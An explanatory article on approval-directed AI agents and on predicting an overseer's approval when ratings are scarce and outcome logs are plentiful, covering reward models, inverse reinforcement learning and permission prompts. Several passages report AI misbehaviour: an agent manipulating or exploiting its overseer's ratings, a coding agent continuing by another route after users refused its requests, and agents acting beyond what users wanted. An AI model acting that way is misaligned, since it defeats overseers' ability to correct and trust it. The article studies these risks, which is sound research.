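# Learning to predict approval when approval labels are scarce and outcome data is abundant

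## Approval-directed agents and the two kinds of data they can learn from

An approval-directed agent is an artificial agent that estimates how highly one person, the overseer, would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed this design in *Approval directed agents* (2014) as an alternative to machines that pursue goals. The overseer cannot rate everything the agent might do, so the agent has to learn to predict ratings, but most of the data available to it contain no ratings.

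### Choosing by approval and choosing by outcome

Christiano calls the overseer Hugh and the agent Arthur. A goal-directed Arthur would hold some measure $U$ of how good an outcome is, work out where each action leads, and pick the action with the best expected result. An approval-directed Arthur uses a function $V$ instead, the rating that Hugh would give the action itself upon reflection:

$$a_{\text{goal}} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,U(\text{outcome}) \mid a\,] \qquad\qquad a_{\text{approval}} = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,V(a)\,]$$

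Consequences still matter under the second rule, because Christiano wants Hugh to rate an action higher if he expects it to have better consequences. But the rule relies on Hugh's forecast, which limits the agent because Arthur does something only if it looks good both to him and to Hugh. In chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if other moves are better.

Hugh still has advantages over doing the work himself, because almost all of his ratings are hypothetical. In a hypothetical rating, he can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a second, with assistants, powerful computers and hindsight to help him. He can also oversee many Arthurs at once with little effort. These advantages depend on Arthur predicting the ratings well.

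Judging actions is also easier for Hugh than judging whole futures. In a follow-up about a year later, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To rate the choice, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the AI's evidence. He doesn't need to find out where it actually is.

How Hugh uses the scale also matters. In Christiano's 2014 example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. Suppose instead (the figures are invented) that Hugh rates a fatal crossing 0, a safe crossing 1 and an unnecessary detour 0.995. The detour then has the higher expected rating, at a little over 0.995 against 0.99. Hugh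 could also rate actions by how sensible they were beforehand, and approve of the crossing only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe.

### What happened, and what the overseer thinks of it

Suppose an office assistant agent files, sends and deletes documents for a manager, who is its overseer. On Monday it emails a contract to a client. The mail server logs that the client opened the attachment after ten minutes and signed on Tuesday. These logs are outcome data, which record what followed an action without judging it, and collecting them for every message takes almost no work. An approval label is the manager's rating of the action, based on the situation as it stood on Monday. She rates sending the contract 0.2 because she wanted to read it first.

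The good outcome and the low rating are both correct. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which compares ways of giving AI agents permission to act, allows for the same mismatch. It treats booking a ride to the airport as required by the user's task, but a participant may still prefer that the agent ask first.

Each approval label takes a person's attention, and it becomes impossible for people to approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The labels are also likely to be unevenly distributed across types of action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent read files without asking, notify the user when it has saved a draft email, and get explicit approval before doing anything irreversible.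 An office assistant that followed this plan would collect a verdict on every permanent deletion, an occasional cancellation of a draft, and almost nothing about filing. Silence after a notification doesn't amount to approval, since the manager may never have looked at it.

### Approval for each part of the agent

A subsystem is a component that makes one kind of decision inside a larger system. The office assistant has at least three. One picks a folder, one decides whether to send a message or leave it as a draft, and one decides whether to delete. It will have others that make internal choices, such as whether to search the archive before answering or how much of a long email thread to read. Christiano wants approval to govern these choices too. For instance, Hugh might rate a chess program's decisions about which lines to explore, but not its final move. If Hugh (hypothetically) thought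 hard about each of billions of such small decisions, the system could be much smarter than he is.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano describes two standards for judging an inner decision. The designer can judge it by its effect on $V(a)$, the approval of the action the system finally outputs, or define a separate function $V_i$ that ranks the options at each inner decision $i$. Christiano prefers separate functions, to the extent that they can be built.

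Christiano argues for this preference in the 2014 post. Hugh will sometimes rate an action highly because he misunderstands it, and an agent that searches for the highest rating may find exactly those actions. If each step of the agent's thinking must be one Hugh would approve of, the agent has no approved reason to look for his mistakes. The argument depends on Hugh judging the steps more reliably than the results, which Christiano assumes but does not show.

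Every subsystem needs its own approval predictor (a learned model that estimates the label the overseer would give), or at least its own labelled examples within a shared predictor. The assistant can't learn from the manager's rating of "send the contract" which folder the signed copy belongs in, or whether it should have read the older half of the thread. The lowest-level operations, such as moving data from one register to another, don't need approval predictions because the program's instructions already specify them.

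Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, estimates that a useful system would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations of possible plans. Even at this level, well above that of registers, no human could make so many evaluations, so a learned substitute has to stand in for the person. Byrnes likes the intuition behind approval-direction but rejects the training methods Christiano later attached to it. He leaves two problems open, one of which is how to obtain the substitute and what happens when its judgments differ from the person's.

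### Which is harder to build?

Under the heading "Relative difficulty?", Christiano concedes that approval-directed subsystems might be harder to build than goal-directed ones, because there is far more data showing that "X leads to Y" than data showing that "the user approves of X". He calls this "a typical AI problem" that typical techniques can address, but he doesn't name the techniques or quantify the gap. In a later post, *Learn policies or goals?*, he adds that data about causes and effects can help a learner predict approval.

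Elsewhere in the 2014 post, however, he writes that the "paucity of data on approval is a huge problem" if developers search through possible agents as black boxes, keeping those that behave well without looking inside. He later withdrew that section's conclusion that such a search probably could not produce approval-directed agents. He is confident that an agent could work out what Hugh approves of, because even a weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him, and an agent in real doubt can consult Hugh, provided that Hugh approves of being consulted.

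He also thought the difficulty was often reversed. He had recently written a function that used a simple, poorly performing heuristic to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his answer. The model's predictions would then determine when to use A, when to use B, and when to ask him for more training data.

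Christiano did not build this version, so the example suggests that learning from approval labels could save work but doesn't measure how much. To learn the same choice from outcomes, he would have had to run both methods from many starting points and trace how much each step contributed to the final result. A programmer who can tell at a glance which method fits can simply record that judgment as a label, but the advantage disappears when the overseer can't tell at a glance.

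Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built something close to what Christiano described. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which of their data it could share with which tools. They used the answers to train a predictor that combined each person's own past decisions with those of similar people. It matched people's decisions 85.1% of the time. When the researchers kept only its most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of the requests. The user would have to decide the rest, as in Christiano's "ask me" option.

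Their results also show that a modest number of labels can substantially improve predictions of approval, at least for one subsystem with a yes-or-no choice. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time. That is slightly worse than answering "allow" to everything, which would have been right for 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions (69.3%) but would have let through every request the person wanted to refuse. A history of one to four queries, each covering several decisions, raised accuracy to 77.7%. However, the scenarios were imagined, sharing data is a narrow kind of action, and the researchers tested only on answers of "always" or "never", which are presumably easier to predict.

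### Learning approval from examples

How Arthur could get hold of Hugh's approval in the first place depends on the tools available. With a system that answers questions in ordinary language, Arthur could simply ask what Hugh would say about an action after a few hours' thought. The hardest case Christiano considers is one in which the only tool is a function learner, which takes examples $f(x) = y$ and predicts the value for a new $x'$. Hugh's approval then has no definition except the examples. His design for this case is a loop:

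1. At time $T$, Arthur has a probabilistic model of two things: what he will observe, and $\text{approval}_T(a)$, the rating that belongs to each action $a$ at that time.
2. He takes the action with the highest expected $\text{approval}_T(a)$.
3. The clock moves on and he records his next observation.
4. Hugh may, if he likes, enter a value $\text{approval}_t(a')$ for any time $t$ and any action $a'$.
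5. Arthur updates his model and starts again.

Hugh's part in step 4 is optional, so the loop can run for a long time without a single label. Hugh can also rate actions Arthur never took. For example, the manager can tell the assistant on Friday that leaving Monday's contract in the drafts folder would have earned a 0.9. The design already mixes the two kinds of data, because the same model receives an observation at every step and a rating whenever Hugh gives one.

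Arthur will eventually learn that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh later types in. Christiano argues that this won't lead Arthur to try to influence Hugh's mood, because in step 2 he compares all the actions against the same prediction of the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flattering note would raise all of the manager's ratings by 0.2, but that in any mood she would rate filing the report 0.1 above sending the note. Whatever the assistant believes about her mood tomorrow, filing has the higher expected rating, so it files the report.

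The protection is incomplete. What Hugh types in the future depends on what Arthur does now, so Arthur's predictions depend partly on predictions about himself. Someone other than Hugh might also get access to the rating input, and that could change Arthur's behaviour as soon as he expected it. Christiano called the idea promising but said he wouldn't want to use it where the stakes were high. Supervised learning had nonetheless become his preferred way of defining approval by the time of *Abstract approval-direction*, largely because people could build such a system with existing tools.

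### Three ways of learning

Supervised learning fits a function to pairs of inputs and correct answers, then applies it to new inputs. For an approval predictor, the input is a situation and an action, and the answer is the overseer's rating. Suppose the office assistant takes 50,000 actions in a year and the manager rates 200 of them. Supervised learning of approval uses only those 200. The same method has far more data for predicting whether anyone will restore a deleted document within a month, because the log eventually records the outcome of every deletion.

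Semi-supervised learning uses both the few labelled examples and the many unlabelled ones. The assistant can learn from the 49,800 unlabelled examples that supplier invoices resemble one another, so a few ratings for filing invoices may be enough for all of them. This works only to the extent that similar actions get similar ratings. A signed contract and its last unsigned draft look nearly identical, but the manager may want to keep one and delete the other.

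Christiano's more detailed proposal, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, would produce this imbalance by design. The system carries out about 99 in 100 of its actions without review. The rest go to a second learner, which can challenge them, and the human operator scores only the challenged ones. Episodes without a score can still be used for semi-supervised learning. Over the assistant's year, about 500 actions would reach the second learner, and the manager would score only those it challenged.

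DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. What it learns to do therefore depends on how the reward is set. If the assistant earns a point for each email that gets a reply within a day, it has an incentive to send the contract before the manager has read it, whereas if the reward is her rating, it has an incentive to wait. She rates only a few actions, so in practice an approval predictor may have to supply the reward for the others. Researchers call a predictor used this way a reward model.

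Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with rewards that arrive long afterwards. Approval makes this unnecessary. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL*, Uesato and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn from information about the supervisor's preferred action. These agents need to maximise only the feedback on the present step. Training can also combine outcome and approval rewards. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner described giving each step a reward for its immediate outcome, often zero in the middle of a plan, plus an approval reward for how much sense the action makes in the long run. The office assistant's reward for sending Monday's email would then depend on the manager's judgement of that action, and Tuesday's signature would not add to it.

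## Why approval labels are scarce and what each one is worth

Approval labels are scarce mainly because each one takes some of the overseer's time, while software logs outcomes automatically. Agents also make many decisions that nobody sees, and their behavior changes over time, which makes older labels less useful. But a label rates the action itself, and a learner may need thousands of outcomes to get the same information.

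### One overseer's day

Suppose an office assistant serves a company's whole staff and makes 100,000 decisions a day (all figures here are invented). One overseer reviews decisions at two minutes each. In an eight-hour day she labels 240 decisions, or 0.24% of the total. Reviewing all of them would take about 3,300 hours, which would require 417 people working eight-hour days, and their judgements would have to match hers.

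Most of the decisions are internal. If 1,000 are visible actions, such as sending a message, and 99,000 are internal choices, such as which search to run, she can review 24% of the visible actions by reviewing nothing else. If she picks at random from all the decisions, she will see two or three visible actions a day. Active learning would let the learner choose which decisions she reviews, but she would still have only 240 labels to give.

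Two minutes is within the range that real annotators need. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models trained partly on human comparisons of two answers, reports that each comparison took between ten seconds and five minutes. The project collected 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, which is about as many decisions as the office assistant makes in a day.

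The price of a judgement depends heavily on who makes it. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) paid people £9 an hour to label TikTok comments for hate speech, at about 19 seconds of paid time per label. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of a human preference between two answers by dividing the wages reported by a 2022 project by its number of samples, so today's price may differ. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), which tests reward models that handle images as well as text, recruited specialists in mathematics and 30 other subjects at $250 an hour.

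| Judgement | Cost of one | Cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech label on a short comment (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | $0.083 | $8,300 |
| Comparison of two answers (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | $0.10–0.70 | $10,000–70,000 |
| Comparison of two answers (Banerjee and colleagues) | $1.30–1.55 | $130,000–155,000 |
| Two minutes of a specialist's time at the *Multimodal RewardBench* rate | $8.33 | $833,000 |

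These prices are for judgements that strangers can make. No hired annotator would have known that the manager wanted to read the contract before it went out. A company can pay annotators to guess what the overseer would say, but the overseer herself has time to make only so many judgements.

Spending on human data is nonetheless large. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang) cites a Bloomberg report that the data-labelling company Scale AI expected sales of $2 billion in 2025, up from about $870 million. These sales can cover many kinds of data, so they don't show how much companies spend on judgements of actions.

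Outcome data is much easier to get than approval labels, but someone still has to keep it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, and only 41 said they logged or audited what the agents did. In the same survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code the agents wrote.

### Labels age as the agent changes

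Researchers can label a collection of images once and train many classifiers on it, because the correct labels don't depend on the classifier. Evaluations of a system's behaviour are harder to reuse, for two reasons Christiano gives in *Efficient feedback*, a post on Arbital. When a system can produce a huge range of outputs, feedback on one system's outputs may not help much in evaluating another's. Systems also affect their surroundings differently and end up in different situations. Developers may therefore need new labels for each new model, or several times while training a single one.

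His example is a system that answers questions. Developers could train it on a database of human-written answers and reuse the database for the next system. But this training treats every answer that differs from the human one as worthless. It also teaches the system to answer as a person would, so it won't learn to admit when it doesn't know a common-sense fact that every person knows. Scoring the system's own answers avoids both problems, but the scores apply to the current version's answers, which change as the system learns.

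On-policy labels are labels on the actions that the system now in training proposes. Suppose the manager rates 200 of the assistant's emails in January, when they are long and formal. By March, the assistant writes two lines and a link. Her January ratings are still correct, but the assistant no longer writes emails like those. Clients now also write back with questions that the long emails used to answer, and she has never rated a reply to that kind of question.

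Her standards may change too. An email that earned 0.7 in January might deserve 0.4 once the assistant has improved. Christiano suggests that comparisons could help, because "this draft is better than that one" can stay true as the overseer becomes stricter. But a comparison only ranks the options shown. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the preferred answer may itself be wrong. For example, an assistant could learn that emailing the contract is better than deleting it, but not that it should have waited.

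Old labels can still be useful. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models on human preferences that other teams had collected, so the labels did not judge the outputs the models produced during training. In their tests of helpfulness, training on between 76 and 769 comparisons from one dataset changed the models' performance little. With 10,000 comparisons, two of the three models did better than they had with any amount of machine-labelled data.

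Small amounts of old data could also do harm. Before training, another model's judge preferred summaries by Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the models tested, to reference summaries 41% of the time. This fell to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and it took about 6,000 comparisons to recover. However, Banerjee and colleagues used the labels to adjust the models directly instead of training a separate approval predictor. They also had no on-policy labels for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much of the harm came from using old labels.

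### One judgement against thousands of outcomes

In *Approval-directed algorithm learning* (2016), Christiano says that training on approval is much easier than reinforcement learning if the approval data exists. The main reason is that an approval label applies to one action, whereas an outcome may depend on everything the agent did beforehand. Suppose the assistant makes 40 decisions on the way to getting a contract signed. The signature doesn't show which of them helped, so a learner has to compare many contracts to find out.

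An invented example shows how many. Suppose that putting the deadline in the subject line raises the chance of a signature within a week from 50% to 52%. The usual approximation for the number of episodes needed with each version of the email is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.50(1-0.50)+0.52(1-0.52)\,\big]}{(0.52-0.50)^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, which means that if the subject line made no difference, the test would still report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, which means the test would detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time. Testing two versions takes about 19,600 episodes in total. The calculation assumes that the assistant chooses between the versions at random and that the clients' decisions are independent.

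Now suppose the learner asks people which version is better, and each person is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of seven is wrong only if three or fewer are right:

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{7}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{\,7-k} \approx 0.033$$

At two minutes each, seven judgements take 14 minutes. The two methods aren't held to quite the same standard, because the statistical test is stricter than necessary for a learner that only has to pick the better version. Picking it with the same 3.3% chance of error takes about 4,200 episodes per version, or 8,400 in all, which is still 1,200 episodes per judgement.

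The result depends heavily on the 80%. A two-point difference is very hard to notice in everyday work, and people who have sent hundreds of contracts may be confidently wrong about subject lines. If each person is right less than half the time, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. Outcome data also becomes much more competitive with approval labels when effects are large. If the new subject line raised signatures from 50% to 70%, about 90 episodes per version would be enough to detect the difference.

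Agreement between annotators gives a rough check on the 80%. If two independent judges are each right with probability $q$ on a two-way choice, they agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$, which is 68% when $q$ is 0.8. Banerjee and colleagues had two members of their own team judge the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. The two judges agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons, which under the same assumptions implies accuracies of about 89% and 72%. At 72%, the majority of seven would be wrong about 10% of the time. The samples are small, and two people can also agree because they make the same mistake.

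Shared mistakes matter even more when the learner takes a majority vote. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is still 80%. A majority vote of seven people gets nearly all the misleading questions wrong, so its overall error rate is 19%, barely better than one person's 20%.

Seven independent judgements of approval may also be hard to get, because approval means one particular overseer's judgement. If the assistant asks the manager the same question seven times, she will probably repeat any mistake. If it asks seven of her colleagues, it will get their own opinions or their guesses about hers.

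The comparison also understates the value of outcome data, because it counts all 19,600 episodes against a single question. If the assistant varied all 40 decisions at random on every contract, and their effects simply added up, the same episodes could test all 40. At 100,000 decisions a day, the assistant would handle 2,500 contracts a day and have enough data for all 40 questions in about eight days. In that time the overseer could settle about 270 questions with seven labels each. Her advantage is greatest for uncommon choices. A choice that comes up in one contract in a hundred would need more than two years of outcome data, and until then the assistant would have to take the worse option in about half of those contracts.

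Even then, the data would show only which subject line gets more signatures, not which one the manager would approve of.

### Can permission clicks serve as labels?

Coding agents seem to offer a way around the shortage. They often ask the user to allow or refuse a command or file change before they make it. Each click is a verdict on an action the current system has just proposed, and the user gives it in the course of ordinary work.

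Users almost always allow the action. Anthropic put the acceptance rate for permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe to allow. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, which suggests they read plans more critically than individual requests.

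Anthropic also reports a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the results in support of a product that replaces these prompts, but surveys by other researchers also suggest that many users don't look closely:

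- Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default.
- Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%.
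- In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 7 of the 18 actions that participants supervised went beyond the assigned task. According to Salerno and colleagues, a human explicitly approved most of the overreach.

The testers' results give a rough estimate of how much evidence a click provides, if "dangerous" stands for actions the user would disapprove of on reflection. The testers allowed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so even if they allowed every safe one, a click on "allow" would be only 1.16 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one (1/0.864). A learner that starts with a 90% estimate that a command is acceptable should raise it to 91% after the click, while a considered judgement that is right 80% of the time would raise it to 97%. It would take nine or ten independent clicks to equal one such judgement, or about 27 at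 the refusal rate late in a session.

Refusals are more informative than approvals. In ordinary use, users refuse 3% of all commands. If they refuse safe commands at the same rate, they are about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a safe one. This is only a rough guide, because it combines figures from two different groups of people. But at a 3% refusal rate, 240 clicks would include only about seven refusals.

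Part of the problem is that a prompt may not show what a command will do, so even a user who reads it carefully can't judge the command's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzes 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The analysis links 31 of the reports to uninformative prompts and 80 to users who had turned prompts off, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

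It is also hard to tell how much a user meant to permit with a click. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude Code had done more than the user wanted, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An approval predictor trained on clicks could make the same mistake.

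Refusals can be ambiguous too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking and continued by another route, and the user couldn't tell whether this respected the refusals. A click doesn't show whether the user objected to one command or to the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and should not by themselves count as evidence of what the user wants in future.

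Some approval clicks probably reflect more careful thought than others. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to secrets without close review. But of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

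Users are also giving fewer of these verdicts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that allow some shell commands in advance. In August, Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on several plans. The user now decides mainly when the reviewer has blocked something, so a learner could infer little from the remaining clicks about the ordinary actions that make up most of the agent's work.

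## Predicting approval from predicted consequences

An agent can predict approval by first estimating an action's consequences and then estimating how the overseer would rate them. The first step can use plentiful outcome data, so only the second needs approval labels. Christiano argues for something close to this in *Learn policies or goals?*, a post on Arbital. The method can save many labels when the overseer rates actions mostly by their results, but fewer when she also cares how the agent achieved them or whether it had permission.

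### Why a few labels might be enough

Christiano wrote the post in reply to researchers who thought an agent could learn goals more easily than it could learn which decisions to make. One of their objections was the shortage of feedback on individual decisions, which Christiano acknowledges but thinks matters little. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Data about causes and effects shows what actions lead to.
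2. People tend to act in ways that get them what they want, so their behaviour is evidence of what they want.
3. The overseer tends to approve of actions that lead to what she wants.
4. A learner can therefore predict much of her approval from the first two kinds of data. It needs approval labels mainly to confirm that steps 2 and 3 are true of her.

The office assistant might see the manager phone clients who haven't signed and apologise to those who received the wrong version. A desire for correct, signed contracts would explain both habits, though she never states it in the records. A few ratings could then confirm that she judges the assistant's emails by the same standard.

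Christiano adds that step 3 is a special case of step 2, because rating an action is something the overseer does. He thinks a person could infer both without seeing any ratings, and that a good predictor probably could too. But an overseer who rates actions to get what she wants might rate strategically. For example, the manager could rate a harmless shortcut low to discourage the assistant from trying riskier ones.

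To show that an agent could work this way, Christiano asks the reader to imagine earning the approval of an alien overseer. One could watch the aliens, infer what they value, and help them get it. An approval-directed agent can use this strategy until it finds a better one, so he expects it to do at least as well in the long run. The example makes the strategy plausible, but it doesn't show how many labels the agent would need before relying on it.

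### Inverse reinforcement learning

Christiano's alien example relies on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with behaviour and looking for a reward that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wanted to model human and animal learning and to give artificial agents suitable rewards. They argued that a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than a list of actions for every situation. Researchers have since used IRL to predict how vehicles will move and to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads.

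A simple version describes each situation and action by a list of features $\phi$, such as whether a contract contains errors, and gives each feature a weight in $w$. TU Berlin's *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture slides, states the condition that the weights must meet:

$$w^\top \mu(\pi^*) \;\ge\; w^\top \mu(\pi) \quad \text{for every other policy } \pi$$

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, and $\mu(\pi)$ is the expected total of each feature under $\pi$, with later amounts counting for less. The condition is that no other policy would have earned more than the expert's.

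Setting every weight to zero also meets this condition, because all policies then get the same reward. Early methods therefore looked for the reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Most later methods assume that people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. They model the probability of an action as proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$.

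Suppose the manager reads 90 of 100 contracts before sending them. The model infers that reading first is worth $\ln(90/10) \approx 2.2$ units more than not reading. But if she files 80 of 100 expense reports late because she procrastinates, the same model infers that late filing is worth $\ln(80/20) \approx 1.4$ units more than filing on time. More records would only increase the model's confidence in that estimate. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) discusses how repeated mistakes distort the results of methods that treat mistakes as random.

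Christiano wants an approval-directed agent to treat the inferred reward as an approximation and depart from it when it predicts that users would object. If the manager has given late reports low ratings, the assistant can file reports on time despite her own habit of filing late.

Some researchers also hope that IRL could help agents make better decisions than people do, by separating the rational part of human behaviour from the mistakes and then improving on that part. Christiano finds this appealing but unproven. He prefers to rely on an overseer helped by another approval-directed agent.

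Demonstrations, as well as approval labels, can give an agent feedback on what it has inferred. Amin, Jiang and Singh study an agent that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent surprises her by acting less well than she would have, she demonstrates what she wanted. The agent tries to keep the number of surprises low.

### Splitting the prediction in two

The two-step prediction can be written as a sum over possible outcomes:

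$$\hat V(s,a) \;=\; \sum_{o} \hat P(o \mid s,a)\;\hat g(o)$$

Here $\hat P(o \mid s,a)$ is the outcome model's estimate of the probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\hat g(o)$ is the predicted rating of an action that leads to $o$. The learner fits $\hat P$ to the logs and $\hat g$ to the approval labels. If an email has a 70% chance of getting a signature within a week, and the manager rates emails 0.9 when they get one in that time and 0.4 otherwise, the email's predicted rating is $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$.

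An invented example shows how much this could reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the assistant faces 100 kinds of situation and can take 100 kinds of action in each, which makes 10,000 pairs. Labels on 500 actions cover at most 5% of the pairs. If the outcomes fall into 20 classes and the labels are spread evenly, each class gets 25 labels. Ratings between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the average rating for each class has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{25} = 0.10$.

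The 5% figure makes the alternative look worse than it is, because any reasonable predictor would also generalise between similar actions. Real labels would be spread unevenly across classes, and a class with only four labels would have a standard error of up to 0.25. Mistakes in the outcome model add to the error. If it assigns 10% of the probability to the wrong outcomes, the predicted rating can be off by up to 0.10 even when $\hat g$ is perfect.

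Another difficulty is that the outcome model may use information the overseer lacks. Suppose the logs show that a client who stops opening emails almost never signs, but the manager hasn't noticed. The model predicts that another reminder won't lead to a signature and will therefore get a low rating, but she would rate it highly. As in Christiano's two-box example on Arbital, she has to judge the action using the system's evidence, so the split works best if the assistant can show her the pattern before she rates the reminder.

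In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea by training simulated robots from comparisons between short stretches of movement. They first trained part of the reward model to predict what would happen next, using every movement the robot had made. A linear layer on top then learned the preferences from the few labelled comparisons. The table gives each robot's average score during training, as a fraction of what a robot trained on the true reward achieved.

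| Task | 50 labels, no outcome prediction | 50 labels, with outcome prediction | 500 labels, no outcome prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Cheetah running | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Metcalf and colleagues say that 50 labels with outcome prediction did as well as 500 without it. In these averages, that is true only for four-legged walking, though outcome prediction gives a large gain at 50 labels on all three tasks. An extra training task that used altered images instead of outcomes barely helped at 50 labels, which suggests that the gain came from predicting outcomes.

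The gains were smaller when a robot arm had to press a button or sweep an object into a hole. With 2,500 labels, outcome prediction raised the score from 0.37 to 0.49 on the button task and from 0.15 to 0.21 on the sweeping task. The version in the table failed on these tasks because the observations looked so alike that the model could predict well by representing them all the same way. An office log in which almost every entry is "no further action" might cause the same problem.

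The experiment also made outcomes unusually informative. A program supplied the comparisons by adding up the true reward, with deliberate errors in some tests, so it never penalized a good result for how the robot achieved it. Metcalf and colleagues think people's preferences are probably about outcomes too, but this experiment couldn't test that.

An outcome model can also help collect labels. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) used one to generate varied behaviour for people to compare, so the robot didn't have to try it all first. The manager could similarly rate emails the assistant had never sent, along with the predicted replies.

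### How many labels do "a few hypotheses" need?

A standard result in learning theory quantifies Christiano's "a few hypotheses". Suppose the learner has $K$ possible rules, each of which assigns "approve" or "disapprove" to every case, and exactly one is always right. The learner collects $n$ labels on randomly chosen cases and discards every rule that mislabels any of them.

A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases survives one label with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$. It survives all $n$ with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The chance that any such rule survives is therefore at most $Ke^{-\varepsilon n}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

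$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the learner has at least a 95% chance of ending up with a rule that is right at least 95% of the time. The number of labels depends on how many rules it has to consider:

| Possible rules | $K$ | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three yes-or-no questions about the overseer | 8 | 102 |
| Approve or disapprove for each of 20 outcome classes | $2^{20}$ | 338 |
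| Any rule that takes 200 bits to specify | $2^{200}$ | about 2,830 |

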